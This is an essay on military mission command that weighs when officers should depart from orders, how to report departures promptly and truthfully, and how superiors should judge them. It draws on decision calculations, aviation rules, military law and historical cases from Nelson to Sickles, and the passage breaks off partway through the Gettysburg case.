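The U.S. Army tells subordinates who are unsure whether to contact their commander or seize a fleeting opportunity that they "should act" if they can do so within the commander's intent. The War Office gave no instruction about doubt, but its conditions for departing from an order imply that an unsure British officer was safer obeying. An officer who doubted that his superior would approve was not satisfied in conscience, so he had no justification for departing. He was to blame for keeping to his orders only when circumstances clearly demanded something else.

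The German regulations of 1906, 1921 and 1933 all warned that failing to act is a more serious fault than choosing the wrong means, and the American field manual of 1941 adopted almost the same principle. The principle gives little help to an officer choosing between obedience and departure, although it appears to support the Americans, because it applies only to inaction. An officer who vigorously carries out an outdated order is acting, and so is one who radios his superior while his soldiers get ready to move. In 1906 the German army paired the principle with a warning against arbitrary decisions and against officers who disobeyed because they thought they knew better. It dropped the warning in 1921 and restored it in 1933.

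One reason to act when in doubt is that the superior's information is often older than the subordinate's. Another is that an opportunity may close while they talk. The U.S. Army warns that waiting for perfect intelligence and synchronisation can increase risk. It also expects many small acts of initiative to add up, because together they force the enemy to react. And because officers can nearly always find something to doubt, a rule requiring them to obey when in doubt would stop most of them from acting on their own judgment.

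The case for obeying when in doubt is that an unsure officer has weak evidence of what his superior wants. If he guesses wrong, people who had no say in the decision may suffer, such as the crews of another brigade queuing at the ford. If he carries out a mistaken order, headquarters and the neighbouring units at least know where he is and can plan around him.

The two texts conflict much less once doubt about the ford is separated from doubt about time. If the captain is sure that the ford serves the purpose but unsure whether an answer will come in time, the American instruction applies, and it is sound because he has good evidence of the intent. If he has plenty of time but is unsure whether the ford is free, both armies would have him ask. If he is unsure about both, neither text settles the matter, and he has to weigh one doubt against the other.

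### A calculation for acting or asking

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that going to the ford serves the commander's intent, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Let q be the chance that the opportunity still exists when a reply arrives.

If the captain goes at once, he can expect pG − (1−p)L. If he asks and waits, the commander approves the move only if it serves the intent, and the captain benefits only if there is still time, so he can expect q × pG. Going at once is better when

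pG(1−q) > (1−p)L.

The left side is what the subordinate expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is what he expects to lose by acting without the commander's knowledge.

Suppose p is 0.8, G is 10 and L is 20, so that blocking another brigade does twice as much harm as an early crossing does good. Going at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4, whatever the value of q. Asking is worth 8q, so the two are equal when q is 0.5.

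| Chance that the opportunity survives (q) | Value of going at once | Value of asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 7.2 | Ask |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.4 | Go |

If q is 1, going first can never be better, which is the reason behind the British rule that an officer with enough time must wait for a reply. The larger L is, the surer the captain must be of the intent before he goes. With these values of G and L, he must be at least two-thirds sure before going is better than doing nothing, even if he cannot ask. If q is 0.9, he must be more than 95% sure to justify going without an answer.

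Subordinates may easily overestimate p. The company commanders in Shattuck's experiment often misjudged what their battalion commander wanted, so a captain who feels 80% sure has reason to check what his confidence is based on. Their success rate is not an estimate of p, though, because some of them failed by doing too little, and acting differently from what the commander wanted need not do harm.

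The calculation assumes that the commander approves only departures that serve the intent, but a real commander makes mistakes. If he approves nine in ten of the good departures and one in ten of the bad ones, asking is worth 6.8q, and the break-even value of q rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. The calculation also gives doing nothing a value of 0. If the brigade instead loses 5 by standing still on the south bank, the break-even value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because an unanswered call now leaves the brigade with that loss. Both changes favour going without asking, as would a message that takes up the commander's attention or that the enemy can intercept.

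The captain can also combine acting and asking, which is called notify and proceed. The U.S. Army says that, as far as possible, subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. Suppose the captain starts for the ford and radios on the way, and there is a 50% chance that the commander will stop him in time if the move is wrong. The expected value is 8 − 2 = 6, which is better than going without reporting, and better than asking and waiting unless q is above 0.75. If the chance of stopping him is 90%, the value rises to 7.6, which is better than waiting even when q is 0.9. Marching four kilometres does no harm until the company gets in another brigade's way, so the battalion has most of the march in which to reply. A captain about to fire on the far bank would not have that time, so he would have to choose between acting and asking.

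### When the subordinate has interests of his own

This calculation assumes that the captain goes wrong only through ignorance, but he might also prefer something his commander doesn't, such as a crossing that is safer for his own company. The economist Wouter Dessein analysed this problem in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). In his model, the subordinate knows the facts and the superior doesn't, and both know how far their preferences differ. The superior can let the subordinate decide, or decide himself after hearing a report he cannot check. Dessein found that the superior does better to delegate as long as the difference in preferences is small relative to his uncertainty about the facts.

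An example based on the model shows why. Suppose the best crossing point lies somewhere along ten kilometres of river, and the battalion commander considers every point equally likely. The captain can see the best point but prefers to cross one kilometre further upstream, where his company has better cover. The commander's loss is the square of the distance, in kilometres, between the crossing point used and the best one. If he delegates, the captain crosses one kilometre from the best point, and the loss is 1. If he decides without a report from the captain, he picks the middle of the stretch, and his average loss is about 8.3.

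If the captain reported an exact figure, the commander would subtract a kilometre, knowing that the captain has a reason to add one. The captain would foresee this and add more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. In this case the captain can credibly say only whether the best point is in the first three kilometres or beyond them. The commander then picks the middle of the part the captain names, and his average loss is about 3.1, which is much better than deciding without a report and much worse than letting a slightly biased captain choose.

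If the captain wanted to go more than about 2.9 kilometres too far, the commander would do better to choose the middle of the uncertain stretch himself. If that stretch were only four kilometres long, the limit would fall to about 1.2 kilometres. A superior who can see more of the ground therefore has less reason to tolerate a subordinate's preferences, which supports the German officers who argued between the wars that radio had reduced the need for independence. The same reasoning explains why armies work so hard to give officers a common outlook, since more delegation is worthwhile when their preferences are closer.

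The calculation for the ford assumes that the commander's reply is always right, which makes asking look better than it is. Dessein's model instead assumes that the superior knows nothing the subordinate doesn't, and that an opportunity never expires while they talk. Dessein found that a superior who delegates but keeps a right of veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the superior and subordinate have severely conflicting interests. That finding would count against notify and proceed if it applied to Arlen. Here, though, the right to stop the captain is worth keeping, because the battalion commander can ask the division whether it has promised the ford to someone else, and the captain can't.

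## Reporting the departure

The battalion commander at Arlen can keep the captain's company from blocking another brigade's ford only if he hears about the march before it ends. The British, German and American armies word the duty to report differently, and the wording affects how much time others have to react.

### How soon and to whom

The War Office wanted both the superior and the affected neighbours to hear of a departure "at once".

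The German rule came later than the British one. In the passages of the 1921 manual that Sonnenberger translates, an officer who alters his mission bears full responsibility for it, but nothing obliges him to report the change. The duty appears in *Truppenführung* in 1933, where anyone who changes a mission or does not accomplish it "has to report this". Sonnenberger thinks the addition reflects the rise of radio. But such a rule does not require radio, because British officers already had the duty when many of their messages travelled by horse or bicycle.

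In Sonnenberger's translation, the 1933 sentence gives no time limit or recipient for the report. The Military Intelligence Service told American readers in 1942 that a German officer had to notify the next higher commander at once. Either German practice was stricter than the 1933 sentence, or the American summary added those requirements.

| | When | To whom | About what |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Office, 1909 | At once | The issuer of the order, and neighbouring commanders whom the change is likely to affect | The departure |
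| *Truppenführung*, 1933, as Sonnenberger translates it | Not specified | Not specified | Changing the mission or not accomplishing it |
| Bundeswehr, as Sonnenberger describes it in 2013 | As soon as possible | Not specified | The deviation from the mission |
| U.S. Army, 2019 | When able | The commander | The new situation |

Suppose the captain leaves Arlen at 05:50 and reaches the ford at 06:50. Under the British rule, he must send his message by the time he sets off. The battalion then has an hour to stop him and forty minutes to redirect the tanks due at the bridge at 06:30. If he decides he is too busy to report until he arrives, the tanks will have been at the ruined bridge for twenty minutes by then.

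The looser American wording also makes the duty harder to enforce. A British officer who reported an hour late had broken the rule unless he'd had no means of sending a message. An American officer can say he was unable to report sooner, and his commander may have no way to check.

The American wording also changes what the officer reports. A captain who radios that the enemy has blown up the bridge has described the new situation, but unless he adds that he is leaving, his commander will still think Company B is at Arlen.

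If the captain has to tell only his commander, the neighbouring units suffer most. Company C, at the quarry, gets the news only when the commander passes it on, and until then it may set off to reinforce soldiers who have gone. If the commander is wounded before he can pass the news on, it doesn't reach Company C at all.

The qualifier "when able" is reasonable, because a captain under fire from the north bank has to get his soldiers into cover before he talks to anyone. A rule that he must report at once would either be broken or do harm. The U.S. Army also says that a subordinate who has time should contact his commander before he acts, so paragraph 1-59 is best read as the minimum for the hardest cases. However, the Army's paragraphs on disciplined initiative do not tell the departing officer to inform his neighbours himself.

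The War Office treated the report of a departure as part of a constant exchange of information. All subordinate commanders had to keep their superiors and neighbours regularly informed of important changes. A superior who considerably modified his orders had to tell the other units affected. If a divisional commander bypassed a brigadier and gave an order directly to a battalion, the divisional and battalion commanders both had to tell the brigadier.

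Those receiving reports also had duties. Each operation order had to state where reports should go, and a brigade or larger formation had to keep a headquarters that could act on messages while its commander was away. Otherwise, an officer who departed from his orders in good faith might send his report to a place where no one could respond.

### What the report should contain

The rules on departures do not list what the message must contain. One can work it out from what the people receiving it have to do next:

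1. What the order was, so that the commander knows which part of his plan no longer holds.
2. What the subordinate is doing instead, with places and times.
3. The new fact that made the order unsuitable. The commander can then see whether it really is new to him.
4. The expected effect on others, such as a road left unguarded or a unit heading for the wrong place.
5. What the subordinate can still reverse, and until when.
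6. What decision he wants from the commander, and by what time he needs it.

The fifth and sixth items are the easiest to forget, because the subordinate has already made up his mind. The commander needs them to know how long he has to intervene and what he should find out first.

The War Office's general advice on messages suits a report of a departure from orders. Writers had to be precise about time and place and avoid vague words such as "dawn", "if possible" and "may". They were to read each message through at least once and, if they could, get somebody else to read it. Spoken messages needed written confirmation whenever practicable, because people often delivered or understood them wrongly in the excitement of battle.

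The most useful instruction is in Section 16 of the same regulations, on reports. It required an officer passing on information to distinguish clearly between what was certain and what he presumed or inferred, name his source, and give reasons for his surmises. The captain at Arlen can see that the bridge is in the river. Because nobody is shooting at him, he infers that the enemy guard has withdrawn, and he infers from his map that tanks can use the ford. If he reports all three as equally certain, the commander may send tanks to the ford without knowing that the captain has judged it only from a map.

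The section deals mainly with reports about the enemy, but the same distinction applies to the commander's intent. A captain who writes that any crossing will do is inferring what the commander wants. He should mark this as an inference, since the commander can confirm or correct it in a few words.

The War Office noted that a commander may benefit greatly from knowing for certain that the enemy was not in a place at a given time. The captain therefore has to say whether he searched the north bank and found nobody, or only looked across and saw nobody.

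Here is a message that meets these requirements:

> Company B to battalion commander, copied to Companies A and C, 05:45. You ordered me to secure the bridge at Arlen by 06:00. I can't, because the enemy has destroyed it. I saw at 05:40 that the middle of the bridge is in the river. At 05:50 I will start for the ford four kilometres upstream, to secure it for the brigade. I expect to arrive at 06:50. I believe tanks can use the ford, because the map shows a track on both banks, but I have not seen it, and I don't know whether another unit has been promised it. I can see nobody on the north bank at Arlen but have not searched there. The tanks due here at 06:30 can't cross, and nobody will be watching this bank after I leave. I can turn back at any time before I reach the ford. Please ask division whether the ford is free and tell me by 06:40. If I hear nothing, I will send scouts ahead and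 occupy the ford only if nobody else is using it.

This takes more than a minute to say over the radio. The captain could first send the two facts others need soonest, that the bridge is gone and that he is leaving for the ford, and send the rest on the march. The War Office put relevance, accuracy and timeliness ahead of length.

Compare this version:

> Company B to battalion commander. 05:45. Reached the river at Arlen at 05:40. No enemy seen on the north bank. We are continuing to secure a crossing for the brigade in line with your intent and are adjusting our position upstream. Will report when in place.

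Every sentence in the message is true. But the commander has discussed only one crossing with this captain, so he will take "a crossing" to mean the bridge and "adjusting our position" to mean a move of a few hundred metres. He will let the tanks come on to Arlen. He won't ask the division about the ford, because he doesn't know anyone is going there. The phrase about his intent makes things worse, since it could lead him to approve a decision he hasn't heard about.

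The captain might leave the lost bridge out of his report on purpose, for fear of blame. He might also leave it out by accident, because he has been staring at the wreckage for five minutes and may not notice that he never mentioned it. A second reader catches this kind of omission.

A commander can test such a report by using it to mark the company's position on his map. He can mark the ford, with a time beside it, from the longer message, but would leave the marker at the bridge if he had only the shorter one.

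### Announcing a departure before making it

The captain's longer message is an example of "notify and proceed," the normal practice under paragraph 1-72 of the U.S. Army's manual. He may go ahead unless he receives a specific refusal, even if no one answers.

A subordinate who reports a departure from orders and gets no reply cannot tell why. The commander may have considered the plan and agreed. He may be reading the message or talking to somebody else, or the radio may be broken.

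Invented numbers like the earlier ones show how much this matters. Suppose again that the captain is 80% sure of the ford. If the commander hears about a wrong move, he objects in time in nine cases out of ten, and he never objects to a right one. The captain hears no objection. If the chance that the message got through is r, the chance that he is right has become

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9r)).

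| Chance that the commander heard the message (r) | Chance that the move is right, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 0% | 80% |

Silence is strong evidence in favour of the move if the commander certainly heard the captain's report. If the radio is dead, silence is no evidence, and the captain is exactly as likely to be wrong as before he called. The danger is that he treats this silence as if the commander had heard him and marches on with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

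A one-word acknowledgement tells an officer who has reported a departure that his report arrived. The War Office wanted officers to send important messages by more than one means and to get confirmation that the messages had arrived. A messenger always brought back a receipt with the date and hour on it. Receiving a message doesn't prove that someone has understood it, so the bearer of a spoken message had to repeat it to the sender before leaving, and the recipient had to write it down.

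The War Office also advised fixed times for some reports, particularly those with negative information. If Company B reports every half hour, the commander can tell from a missing report that something may be wrong.

#### "Unless otherwise directed"

The U.S. Navy's set phrase for notify and proceed is "unless otherwise directed", which sailors shorten to UNODIR. A ship's captain might signal that, unless otherwise directed, he will leave his patrol area at 18:00 to refuel. If he hears nothing by then, he goes. The deadline is an advantage over the Army's general rule because the admiral knows how long he has to object.

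An admiral's silence is poor evidence of consent if he has had no real chance to reply. He may not have seen the signal, or two staff officers may each have assumed that the other was dealing with it. A captain who expects a refusal can also send his message minutes before he acts, and the consent he then claims means very little. An admiral who wants honest notices therefore has to insist on a minimum time for an answer.

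#### Command by negation

Under command by negation, a subordinate uses authority his superior has already given him, and the superior steps in only to stop him. An article for the Australian Army Research Centre treats the term as essentially equivalent to the Australian navy's "command by veto". It defines the practice as delegating authority within set limits to speed up decisions, with the delegating officer present when the authority is used.

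In a U.S. Navy carrier group, the admiral can put one officer in charge of air defence and another in charge of fighting submarines. Suppose the air-defence officer sends two fighters towards an unidentified aircraft and announces it on a radio channel the admiral is monitoring. He doesn't need permission and isn't departing from his orders. The admiral's silence means only that he has seen no reason to intervene.

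The officer may read too much into the admiral's silence. He may think the admiral has checked the decision and agreed with it, when the admiral was actually listening to a report about a submarine. He may also announce something beyond his authority, such as sending away a ship that belongs to another officer's command, and take silence as permission. Silence doesn't permit this, because the admiral's veto applies only to decisions the officer has been given authority to make.

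An officer also needs to know when his superior has left. If his admiral has left the channel, the officer may keep his delegated powers, but he has lost the person who would have caught his mistakes.

#### "I intend to" on USS Santa Fe

David Marquet took command of the American submarine USS Santa Fe in 1999 and described his methods in *Turn the Ship Around!* (2012). During a drill he ordered a speed that the submarine's backup motor did not have. The officer of the deck, who directed the ship's movements during that watch, knew that the order was impossible but passed it on without telling Marquet. When Marquet asked him why, he answered that the captain had told him to.

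Marquet then stopped giving most orders and had his officers announce their plans. An officer might say "I intend to submerge the ship", and Marquet would reply "Very well". He kept asking the same questions, so his officers began to answer them in advance, adding that they had checked the depth of the water, that everyone was below and that the crew was ready to dive. Marquet kept the decision to fire weapons for himself.

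This resembles paragraph 1-72, except that Marquet answered aloud, so an officer who did not hear "Very well" had reason to ask again. The risk is instead that a captain who says the same two words fifty times a day may stop thinking about them. The added details reduce that risk by giving him something to check.

The evidence for the method is mostly Marquet's own account. He made many other changes on the submarine, so its much better inspection results cannot show how much the method contributed. A submarine captain is also seldom more than a minute's walk from his officers, whereas the battalion commander at Arlen may be out of reach for hours.

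### Emergency deviations in civil aviation

American pilots work under a stricter version of these rules. A clearance is air traffic control's authorisation to fly a particular route at a particular height. Under section 91.123 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, a pilot who has accepted one may not deviate from it unless he gets an amended clearance, has an emergency, or is following an instruction from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system to climb or descend. If he deviates because of an emergency or a collision-avoidance instruction, he must notify air traffic control "as soon as possible". A pilot who is unsure what his clearance means must ask immediately.

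Section 91.3 gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, he may break any of the flight rules in that part of the regulations as far as needed to meet the emergency. If he does, he must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if it asks for one.

The pilot thus owes at most two reports. He makes a quick one to the controller, who needs it to keep other aircraft out of the way, and the full explanation can wait until he is on the ground. An army could divide the duty the same way. The captain at Arlen needs a few seconds to tell the battalion that he is going to the ford, and he can explain his decision that evening.

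Pilots also learn to "aviate, navigate, communicate", in that order. A pilot who must report "as soon as possible" can therefore get the aircraft under control first, much as a captain who must report "when able" can first get his soldiers into cover.

Telling the controller rather than the airline serves the same purpose as the British notice to neighbours. One message is enough because the controller is in contact with the other aircraft nearby.

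In ordinary flight, a pilot may not notify the controller of a change and proceed. A pilot who would simply like to fly higher has to request it and wait for approval, and the controller's silence does not count as permission. This fits the calculation for acting or asking. The controller usually replies within seconds, so the pilot almost never loses the opportunity by waiting, and a wrong guess could cause a collision.

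Aviation also has a procedure for radio failure. A pilot whose radio has failed signals this by setting his transponder, the device that identifies the aircraft on radar, to the code 7600. If he is flying on instruments in cloud, the regulations prescribe which route and height to keep, so the controller can predict where he will go. A battalion commander can similarly agree with each captain before an attack on what the captain will do if the radio fails.

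A mid-air collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 shows the danger of reporting a departure too late. A controller saw a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft converging and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems signalled the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing that the Boeing was also descending. According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, the Boeing's crew announced their descent only seconds before the collision, and the controller, who was covering two workstations, did not take it in. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

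Under current international procedures, a pilot follows the collision-avoidance system even if the controller has told him something else. Once the pilot has reported the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

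## Judging a departure afterwards

The captain's message about the ruined bridge at Arlen reaches the battalion commander at 05:45, when the brigade's first tanks are 45 minutes away and Company B is about to leave for the ford. The commander has to decide at once what everybody does next, and can judge that evening whether the captain was right to go.

### The superior's reply

The commander acknowledges the message, halts the tanks short of the river, tells Companies A and C what has happened, and asks the division whether the ford is free. He needs to do all this whatever he thinks of the captain's decision.

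If the ford is free, the commander can accept the departure. He should say more than "carry on", because the captain needs to know whether and when the tanks will follow. Once the commander orders him to secure the ford by 06:50 for tanks arriving at 07:15, the captain is no longer departing from his orders, and the decision is the commander's.

If the division has promised the ford to another brigade, the commander countermands the move and tells the captain where to stop and why. Without the reason, the captain might wrongly conclude that his commander insists on crossing at Arlen. After a countermand, the captain would need a new fact before he could depart from his orders again.

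The commander can also let the move go ahead and adjust the other units. He might send Company C to watch the river at Arlen, which Company B has left unguarded. If Company B is already fighting at the ford when he hears of the move, an order to turn back could do more damage than the departure did, and he will help most by sending artillery and ambulances to the ford.

He should keep the message. It was written before anyone knew how the morning would end, and it records what the captain knew and what he only inferred. By evening everyone in the battalion will know whether tanks could use the ford, and some will believe it was obvious all along.

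### Three questions

A superior judging a departure has three things to find out:

- Was the decision sound, given what the subordinate knew or could have learned in time?
- Did he report it promptly and truthfully?
- Did it succeed?

A captain's decision and report can be good even when the result is bad. Suppose the captain goes to the ford on good evidence, reports at once, and finds that rain upstream has made the water too deep for tanks. His decision was sound and his report was good, but he failed. Another captain has a working radio but doesn't report, because he wants the credit for finding the crossing. The ford happens to be free and shallow, and the brigade crosses. If the battalion commander looks only at the result, he will reward the second captain and punish the first.

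Suppose 200 captains depart from their orders. Of these, 180 judge carefully and succeed 80% of the time, and 20 are reckless and succeed 30% of the time. Careful captains will account for 36 of the 50 failures. If the army dismisses every captain who fails and decorates every one who succeeds, it will lose those 36 and decorate 6 reckless captains who were lucky.

The result is still some evidence of the captain's judgment. Reckless captains make up 10% of the whole group but 28% of those who failed, so a failure is a good reason to look closely at how the captain decided. A successful departure should be examined just as closely, because otherwise nobody will discover that the captain never checked whether the ford was free. Results over a career are better evidence than a single result, since luck evens out over many decisions.

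Judging by success also changes what captains do beforehand. Suppose a captain values a medal for success at 1 and dismissal for failure at −10, and nobody blames him for keeping to an outdated order. He will depart only if he is more than 91% sure of success. In the earlier ford calculation, his commander would want him to go if he was more than 67% sure and couldn't ask. A captain who is 80% sure will therefore stay at the ruined bridge, which is safe for him but bad for the brigade.

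A captain who expects dismissal if he fails also has a reason to say nothing until he knows how things have turned out. If the ford proves usable, he announces his success, and if not, he may describe the march as a reconnaissance. Either way, the report comes too late for the tanks and the neighbouring companies. A commander who wants early reports has to punish concealment even when the departure succeeds, and treat an honest report of failure noticeably better than concealment.

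The U.S. Army's 1941 field manual told a commander to judge his own decision by whether it would further the higher commander's intentions, a test that does not depend on the result. Sonnenberger notes that historical examples suggest one can tell a valid departure from an invalid one only afterwards, by whether it worked. He thinks an army that demands initiative must set the limits in advance, and the tests for departing from an order are an attempt to do that.

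### What the U.S. Army promises its subordinates

Paragraphs 1-20 and 1-58 of the U.S. Army's manual leave responsibility with the commander who delegates authority. The battalion commander can therefore reprimand the captain for how he used that authority, but he can't put all the blame on the captain when he answers to the brigade commander. His own conduct also comes into question, because he had a duty to check on his subordinates, give them a usable intent, and make sure they had the training to act on it. If he had issued the version of his intent that covered only the bridge, he would share the blame for a captain who sat beside the wreckage.

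The Army's tolerance of mistakes is more limited than people often suppose. Paragraph 1-65 tells commanders to accept risk and "underwrite the good faith mistakes of subordinates in training", which it says means before the unit is committed to combat. Underwriting a mistake means accepting the consequences instead of passing them down. The same paragraph says that subordinates learn to act because they know their commander will back their decisions, and other paragraphs say that they show more initiative if they expect him to support the outcome. Those sentences do not promise the same support in battle, though an officer could read them that way. The captain at Arlen therefore has to guess whether a sound decision that kills soldiers will count as a good-faith mistake.

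The manual's introduction gives a wartime example, the American armoured raids into Baghdad in 2003. David Perkins, who commanded the brigade, writes that the corps and division commanders underwrote the risks their subordinates took. Because the raids succeeded, they did not test whether those commanders would have supported their subordinates after a failure.

### Milley's "disciplined disobedience"

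General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, said at a public event on 4 May 2017 that a subordinate must understand that he is free "to disobey a specific order, a specified task, in order to accomplish the purpose". *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports his example of an officer who is ordered to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy, but finds the enemy on Hill 102. Milley said the officer should take Hill 102 and shouldn't have to call back and ask.

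Milley said the disobedience had to be disciplined and serve a higher purpose. Barno and Bensahel (2017), in *Three Things the Army Chief of Staff Wants You to Know*, quote him as saying that it must also be done "with trust and integrity" and be morally and ethically correct. They note that one of his predecessors had endorsed "selective disobedience" in the late 1970s, so the idea was less new than the headlines suggested. Milley was still defending his phrase in January 2019, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump's Pick for Joint Chiefs Praises Allies, Kurds, Mattis Strategy* (2019).

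The hill example is weaker than it looks. Under the manual that the Army published two years later, the officer should try to tell his commander first if he has a working radio and a few minutes. The commander may know that another battalion is about to shell Hill 102.

Milley invited subordinates to disobey, but his answer on failure was harsher. According to Breaking Defense's *Let Leaders Off The Electronic Leash* (2017), he said of subordinates given a purpose and trusted to achieve it: "If they achieve it, great, hang a medal (on them)". If they fail, "you fire them". This standard judges them by success alone, but when the moderator and a reporter pressed him, he said that the freedom to fail depended on the failure. He distinguished losing a battle from lesser failures, which could be teachable moments, and said that officers who did stupid, immoral or illegal things would get no second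 chance.

A scholar at the Army War College, speaking to the same reporter, asked whether the Army was willing to underwrite an officer who loses communications, uses disciplined initiative, and ends up with too many casualties or a friendly-fire incident. "We're still grappling with that," the scholar said, adding that it is easy to second-guess a decision later in an office. The 2019 manual didn't settle the question, because its explicit tolerance of mistakes covers only training, which is roughly the limit Milley had set.

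### Whether the law allows it

Milley chose the word "disobey", which is also the word for a crime in American military law. According to the legal website Lawfare, that law imposes a duty to obey lawful orders and expressly forbids two types of disobedience. Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it an offence to willfully disobey a lawful command from a superior commissioned officer, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death. Article 92 covers failure to obey other lawful orders and regulations, and also dereliction of duty. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets out how the code applies, defines willful disobedience as an intentional defiance of authority and states that conscience, religion or personal philosophy cannot excuse disobeying a lawful order.

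The Manual lists no defence of having served the commander's intent. The captain at Arlen hardly needs one, because the bridge had fallen into the river and he could not secure it, and inability is a defence. The captain in the first section, who left his hill because a landslide had buried the road below it, is more exposed because he could have obeyed. His best argument would be that he did not defy anyone. His colonel gave him a purpose along with the task, the Army requires its officers to act on that purpose when the task no longer serves it, and he sent two soldiers to tell her what he had done. The report would be valuable evidence, since people who mean to defy a superior don't usually hurry to inform her. It wouldn't protect him if she then ordered him to return and he ignored the order.

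A related American case is that of Captain Lawrence Rockwood, who in September 1994 was a counter-intelligence officer with the American-led force in Haiti. He feared that prisoners in the National Penitentiary in Port-au-Prince faced torture and murder. President Clinton had said on television that one reason for the intervention was to stop atrocities, and Rockwood took this as the intent. He raised his concerns with his superiors and, on the morning of 30 September, complained formally to the inspector general. That evening he skipped his shift, climbed over the perimeter wall, and went to inspect the prison alone with a loaded rifle.

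The court-martial acquitted Rockwood of failing to obey orders under Article 92. It convicted him of leaving his post, of walking out of the hospital where he had been sent for psychiatric evaluation, and of disrespect and disobedience towards the lieutenant colonel who told him to be quiet. It sentenced him to dismissal. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld the result in *United States v. Rockwood* (1999). It held that justification covers acts done in the proper performance of a legal duty, and Rockwood could point to no law requiring him to leave his post for the prison. Protecting the force had to be weighed against other aims, and the court wrote, "It is the commander, not the subordinate, who must assess these competing concerns".

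Rockwood's case is a weak guide to ordinary departures because he had time to wait for an answer and relied on the President's intent rather than his own commander's. He also knew only part of that intent. Four days after the speech he relied on, the President had said that his first concern was the safety of the troops, a statement Rockwood didn't recall seeing. Rockwood had no current information about the prison either. A military police colonel who toured it the next morning found it filthy, saw no signs of torture and reported to the task force commander that day. In a footnote, the judges left open whether the need to perform a more important function could ever excuse an officer for disobeying a lawful order.

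In German law, criminal liability depends more on the consequences. The Soldiers' Act requires a soldier to carry out orders to the best of his ability, completely, conscientiously and without delay. Under section 19 of the Military Penal Code, disobedience becomes a crime when it at least negligently causes a serious consequence, such as danger to somebody's life or to the fighting readiness of the troops. The usual maximum is three years in prison. Disobedience without such a consequence normally leads to disciplinary measures. A soldier who keeps refusing after his superior has repeated the order commits a separate offence under section 20, whether or not any harm follows.

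This code contains no defence of serving the intent either. A German captain who left his hill and stopped the tanks would probably have committed no crime, because no serious harm came of it. If the enemy then took the hill and killed soldiers in the valley, a court would have to ask whether he was negligent, and only then would the soundness of his decision matter. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted a major who had refused to work on software that he feared would support the war in Iraq, and it interpreted the duty to obey conscientiously as requiring soldiers to think about consequences when they obey. The major refused on grounds of conscience, but the same reading would help an officer who departed from an order because it had become pointless.

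So the objection that doctrine invites what the law punishes has some force. An essay published by The Forge, an Australian military education website, raises it about Australia, where mission command operates under a legal duty to follow lawful orders, with no room to vary them. The essay argues that this is why so few Australian officers practise mission command as the Germans do. It adds that an army cannot reasonably hold a subordinate responsible if he has no right to question or adjust his orders. However, the German freedom it admires owes more to custom and training than to German statutes, which demand obedience as strictly as any other country's.

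The conflict seldom reaches a court. An article in War on the Rocks that weighs several arguments for military disobedience calls the mission-command argument the least problematic, since most people agree that soldiers shouldn't carry out obviously counterproductive orders. American commanders also have wide discretion over whether to bring charges, and they have little reason to charge an officer whose departure served their purpose. But the officer still depends on his superior's goodwill after the result is known. A commander can easily reduce this risk by stating in the order that subordinates may change their tasks to achieve his intent if they report the change. A captain who departs from his task within those limits is then using authority he has been given.

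### Four departures

The table gives a verdict on each case, and the reasons follow.

| | Sound on what he knew? | Reported promptly and truthfully? | Did it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson, 1801 | Yes | Only by a signal flag | Yes |
| Sickles, 1863 | Probably not | No | The army won, but his corps suffered terribly |
| Kluck, 1914 | Disputed, probably not | Truthfully, but late | No |
| Sponeck, 1941 | Probably | At once, but then out of contact | It saved the division and lost the ground |

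#### Nelson at Copenhagen

On 2 April 1801 Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson attacked the Danish fleet moored off Copenhagen. Admiral Sir Hyde Parker, who had ordered the attack, stayed several miles away with the rest of the British ships. Three of Nelson's ships of the line had run aground, and Parker could see their distress signals but little else. After about three hours of firing, he signalled to discontinue the action.

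Nelson acknowledged Parker's signal but did not repeat it to his own ships, and he kept his own signal for close action flying. According to Colonel William Stewart, who was beside him, he put his telescope to his blind eye and said that he really did not see the signal. Some historians doubt the telescope story, but nobody disputes that Nelson knew what Parker had signalled.

Nelson's decision not to withdraw was sound. He could see that the Danish fire was weakening, and Parker couldn't. To withdraw, his ships would have had to pass an undamaged fort through a narrow, shallow channel. Two of them, including his flagship, ran aground there when they later left under a truce. He had no time to discuss the order with Parker, because messages had to go by rowing boat.

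Nelson did less well on the report. The close-action flag showed Parker, if he could make it out through the smoke, that Nelson was fighting on, but not why. Nelson's letter to Parker the next day describes the battle without mentioning the signal.

Historians disagree about whether Nelson disobeyed. Parker's chaplain later said the two admirals had agreed beforehand that the signal would permit Nelson to retire if he thought fit. But the signal was addressed to every ship, and the frigates obeyed it. Their commander, Captain Edward Riou, who was killed as they turned away, had apparently not been told of any such agreement.

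Denmark agreed to an armistice, the government made Nelson a viscount, and he replaced Parker within weeks. If he had lost the squadron, he might well have been court-martialed for the same decision, made on the same evidence.

#### Sickles at Gettysburg

On 2 July 1863 General George Meade, commanding the Union army, ordered Major General Daniel Sickles to hold the southern end of Cemetery Ridge with his corps of about 10,000 men. The line was to run from the neighbouring corps to a hill called Little Round Top. Sickles preferred the higher ground ahead, around a peach orchard, and feared that the Confederates would put guns there.

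Sickles went to Meade's headquarters that morning and asked whether he could place his troops as he judged best. Meade said he could, within his existing instructions, and sent his chief of artillery to look at the ground. The artillery chief declined to authorise a move. Sickles then learned that Confederate infantry was in the woods opposite. In the afternoon he marched his whole corps forward more than half a mile without telling Meade or the commander of the neighbouring corps. The move opened a gap between the two corps and left Little Round Top undefended.

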